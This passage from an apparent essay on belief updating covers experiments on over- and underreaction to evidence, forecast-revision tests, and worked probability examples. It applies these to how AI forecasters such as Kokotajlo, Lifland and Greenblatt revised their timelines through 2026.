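The one-point error in the top row means that people treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was. Someone who repeated that error with every piece of weak news would build up a large error. Earlier experiments had mostly missed this overreaction. In a survey of 21 papers that used comparable signals, every experiment that showed participants a single signal used one that was at least 60% accurate.

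Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people can tell which way evidence points but can only estimate its strength. People know their estimates are rough, so they adjust them towards a moderate strength, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. As the explanation predicts, the errors were larger among participants with less practice and among those who scored lower on a test of reasoning. But the explanation applies only when people notice the evidence and know which way it points. If they ignore very weak evidence, they will underreact to it.

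Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game progressed. The fans overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets that took the lead near the end, which are strong evidence. The average response switched from overreaction to underreaction in the third quarter.

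Sports-betting prices and S&P 500 options, whose prices imply probabilities for the index's future level, showed a similar pattern on the movement test, with prices moving too much when the outcome was far off. In the options market, the excess disappeared or reversed in a contract's last two weeks. Augenblick and colleagues used time remaining as a proxy for signal strength, since today's news is usually more informative about tomorrow's index than about its level in three months. This evidence suggests that people are more likely to overreact than underreact to a steady flow of weak news about a distant outcome, and more likely to underreact to a single decisive result.

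*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people attend to only part of a problem and process it imprecisely. The model predicts that people overreact in complex environments and when signals are noisy.

### When one revision predicts the next

Economists have another way to detect underreaction, one closer to the complaint that a forecaster should have updated fully already. They collect successive forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation in a given year, and check whether one revision predicts the next. A rational forecaster's revisions should not be predictable from her earlier ones. If her revisions tend to be followed by more in the same direction, she is underreacting, and if they tend to reverse, she is overreacting. William Nordhaus (1987) set out this test and found that revisions in the forecasts he examined tended to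 continue in the same direction.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) used a related test, which compares revisions with later errors. If forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 3% and inflation then tends to come in above 3%, they raised it too little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found this pattern in the average forecasts of professional forecasters. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for most series when they looked at individual forecasters. After a forecaster raised her forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it, so she had raised it too much.

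Both findings can be true because people don't all learn the same things at the same time. Suppose every member of a group puts an event at 40%, and then news comes out that justifies 50%. Half the group learns the news in January and overreacts, going to 54%, which raises the group average to 47%. In February, those members correct themselves to 50% while the other half learns the news and goes to 54%, which raises the average to 52%. In March, everyone settles at 50%. Every member overreacted and then corrected, but the average rose in two steps, and the first step was too small. A steady trend in an average of many forecasters is therefore poor evidence that any one of them is updating too slowly.

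The same person can also make both errors. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they judged the underlying state and overreacted when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. Someone reading a company's results might revise her opinion of the company too little and her forecast of its next results too much. Edwards found conservatism in tasks of the first kind, so his finding gives little reason to assume that people also update too little when they forecast future events.

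Language models can underreact as well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) found that models given news about Metaculus questions generally changed their forecasts less than the site's users did. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models.

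## Whether the evidence justifies shortening AI timelines step by step

People who defend gradual shortening in writing seldom cite the tournament research and argue mostly from probability theory, as Lewis does. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* does the same and mentions no forecasting studies. It argues that critics see a trend in someone's beliefs, extrapolate it, and wrongly think conservation of expected evidence requires moving to the endpoint. It also argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who updates slowly is making a mistake, because people rarely publish the whole model behind a forecast, and others rarely read it in full when they do.

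One commenter on the essay said his median had moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and that most of his substantial changes had shortened his timeline. Some of these changes fit the essay's defence. When OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, he initially gave a 30% chance that the trend of improvement would stop. It continued, so he shortened his timeline, and he would presumably have lengthened it sharply if the trend had broken. Another change came when he stopped relying on Metaculus and AI researchers' opinions and formed his own view. No outside event prompted that change, and he could have made it earlier.

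*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) directly calls for small, frequent updates, but its argument comes from software engineering, where programmers record each change to their code along with a reason. In April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought his median forecast for an "automated coder" forward by 18 months, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The post objects that he bundled four changes to his forecasting model, and that he justified the one behind about half of the shift by saying a new AI model had impressed him. Kokotajlo replied that his group could publish small changes as they happened, though he worried about the effort. Doing so would get each piece of news into the forecast sooner, but it would not show whether he should have reached mid-2028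 a year before.

Kokotajlo summarised the tournament research in 2019, but the AI Futures Project explains its revisions by new data and changes to its model. It seems right to rely on those reasons, because the tournament findings would give the revisions little support. The tournament questions lasted only a few months, and small updates were correlated with accuracy mainly because the first forecasts were already close. A forecaster whose median has moved by decades can't claim that her first forecast was close, however small her latest revision.

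### Two possible arrival dates

Probability theory offers a better defence of gradual updating. Suppose AI of a given level will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and each year brings news of either fast or slow progress. The chance of fast news in any year is 80% if the true date is 2030 and 40% if it is 2050. A forecaster who gives 2030 a 70% chance has an expected date of 0.7 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2050, or 2036. Her chance of seeing fast news this year is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%, and she uses Bayes' rule to update her forecast once she sees the news.

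| This year's news | Chance | Probability of 2030 afterwards | Expected date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 68% | 82% | 2033.5 |
| Slow | 32% | 44% | 2041.3 |

She will probably shorten her timeline by two and a half years, but she might lengthen it by more than five, and the probability-weighted average of the two possible new dates is still 2036. If she anticipated the trend by claiming to be certain of 2030, her expected Brier score would worsen from 0.42 to 0.60.

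She has a 38% chance of shortening her timeline in each of three consecutive years. If she did, her expected date would go from 2036 to 2033.5, then 2031.9, then 2031.0, and a critic might accuse her of updating too slowly even though she had made no mistake. The steps shrink because each update leaves less uncertainty for the next to resolve. This model can't be used to defend a forecaster who starts from a similar position and keeps shortening by two or three years every year.

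It also doesn't justify thinking AI is far off while expecting to keep shortening one's timeline. For someone who gives 2030 a 20% chance, the expected date is 2046 and the chance of fast news is only 48%, so their timeline is slightly more likely to lengthen than to shorten. Carlsmith and Lewis both think people should usually expect evidence to favour what they already believe, and Carlsmith treats steady movement the other way as a warning sign.

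Medians needn't obey the rule, and a forecaster can expect hers to move much further. Suppose she gives 2030 a 40% chance and 2050 a 60% chance, so her median is 2050. Fast news now has a 56% chance of arriving and would raise the probability of 2030 to 57%, which would move her median to 2030. Slow news would leave it at 2050. Her median after the news is therefore about 2039 on average, eleven years earlier than her present one, while her expected date is 2042 both now and on average after the news. Critics can't show that a forecaster has made an error just by pointing out that she expects her median to fall.

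A forecaster who repeatedly moves her expected date for AI earlier also has to overcome the deadline effect. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year, every year that passes without it makes her expected date a year later, so she needs evidence strong enough to outweigh that delay.

### How far a forecast can predictably move

Carlsmith also asks how large a predictable update can be. He is writing about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the same arithmetic applies to the probability of arrival by a given date. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile on, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You are 80% sure that there will be no sign and that your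 chance of dying will rise to 10%. You can't raise it to 10% now, because the sign might appear and reduce it to zero.

The predictable rise is only two points. If a passenger passes the spot, sees no sign, and jumps from 8% to 50%, she must have learned something else, or her original estimate was wrong.

Carlsmith's limit is that a forecaster should give at most a 1/x chance to her probability ever growing x-fold. If a forecaster at 10% had a three-in-ten chance of reaching 50%, that possibility alone would contribute 15 points to her average future forecast, more than her current 10. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 can give at most a one-in-two chance to ever reaching 40%, and at most one in four to reaching 80%. The limit allows timelines to shorten a good deal, but a forecaster who starts very low and expects to become a believer soon has broken it.

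He uses his own forecast as a cautionary example. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, which implied that he would be 92% confident of survival once such AI existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he expected to put the risk at 30% by that point, for example, his original forecast should have been at least 0.65 × 30%, or nearly 20%.

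He thinks the mistake comes from failing to take distant events seriously at a gut level. A person may fully expect impressive AI models and still be shaken when they arrive. Suppose she says today that she would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if a future model proved "scary smart". She should then be willing to agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, with the sale going through only if the model is that good. When the model appears, her estimate jumps to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

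The case for updating fully now depends on trusting the later reaction, which might be the faulty one. Carlsmith admits that someone with a fear of flying who knows she will overestimate the risk of a crash once on board shouldn't raise her estimate at home. He trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen more, and he calls this a judgment.

### Revisions in both directions

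The dispute is premised on AI forecasters repeatedly shortening their timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives dated forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario of rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the project now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

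| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | none recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | none recorded |
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

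Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough because the project inferred them from the chances he gave to human-level AI by 2040. Those chances were 30% and then 40%, so a difference of ten percentage points appears in the table as a twenty-year change.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their timelines repeatedly before lengthening them. Kokotajlo lengthened his four times between February 2025 and January 2026, partly because events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland had shortened his five times in a row by April 2025. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have looked wrong by November 2025 but right a year later.

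Critics can still fairly question Lifland's long run of updates toward shorter timelines. In 2021, he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036, and by April 2025 his median was 2031. By Carlsmith's limit, his 2021 forecast allowed at most roughly a one-in-five chance of such a rise, which makes the rise surprising but not strong evidence that he updated badly. In 2022, he had ordinary evidence for moving, because he found that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of AI models. He no longer remembers exactly why he shortened his timeline by three years in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Unless those people knew something he didn't, he had either been too slow to consider their arguments or was now giving their company too much weight.

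Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered one of his forecasts and later raised it to about where it had started. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, but had seen only steady progress. A commenter asked whether he was overreacting to one model release. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the probability to about 26%, after two rounds of new models had beaten his expectations. Good evidence may have justified both changes, but he could also have overreacted and then corrected himself. He admits that his numbers shift noticeably when he thinks about them for another week.

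The Metaculus median for general AI has likewise moved by five years in each direction. The rule restricts only what forecasters expect to do next, and these histories don't show that. A few remarks come close to stating an expectation, including the subtitle of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 post, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In a reply to a reader, the project explained that evidence for a later date might leave it less confident, because the probability would spread over many more years. Greenblatt noted that his timelines are long mainly because many separate factors could each turn out slow, so his timeline gets shorter if even one of them goes as he thinks most likely. Both the reply and Greenblatt's remark describe a forecast with a long late tail, which behaves much like the 2030 and 2050 example.

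### The jump of November 2026

The project's latest large revision followed a much smaller one. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them, partly because three methods of extrapolation had given Kokotajlo nearly the same answer. Less than three months later, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless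 somebody deliberately slows development.

Given their August beliefs, they couldn't have made this move early, because a 4% chance of news that would bring an expected date forward by two years justifies moving it by only about one month. The critics have better evidence that the 4% figure was too low. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, which the August post discusses, implied that the extra speed programmers gained from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff may well exaggerate, so some discount was reasonable, but the shorter figure would have moved his forecast part of the way in August. Lifland and colleagues have not settled on why their model failed, and an overconfident model would explain the failure as well as a reluctance to update would.

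Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had shortened many people's timelines. A reader who shortens their own timeline again for each forecaster METR persuaded would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

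### Superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, which matters to anyone who wants to apply their habits to the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored well above their forecasts on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

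The same error appeared in a later panel run by the institute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year, and it could by April. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% in September.

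These results show that the forecasts were too low, but not that the forecasters updated too slowly. Showing that would take successive forecasts by the same people on the same questions, with revisions that kept falling short. The published comparisons mostly compare one forecast with one outcome. The questions also depend on each other. If AI progress in general speeds up, a forecaster will be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so three misses are little more evidence than one.

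Todd describes making one error of each kind. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the old one. Such a forecast will be too low if progress stays fast and too high if it doesn't, just as an expected date of 2036 is wrong whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He needed later evidence to know which trend would hold. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on these tests represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected that error at once, without new evidence.

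Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in two studies three years apart, which is harder to excuse than doing so once. Those who saw models exceed their 2022 forecasts had good reason to raise the next set, but as a group they did not raise them enough. This is the best available evidence that skilled forecasters have been slow to update on AI, though the two studies may not have included the same people. The evidence concerns test scores and revenue more than when a given kind of AI will arrive. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so a forecaster who raises her predictions for the next round of tests still has to decide how much to shorten her timeline.
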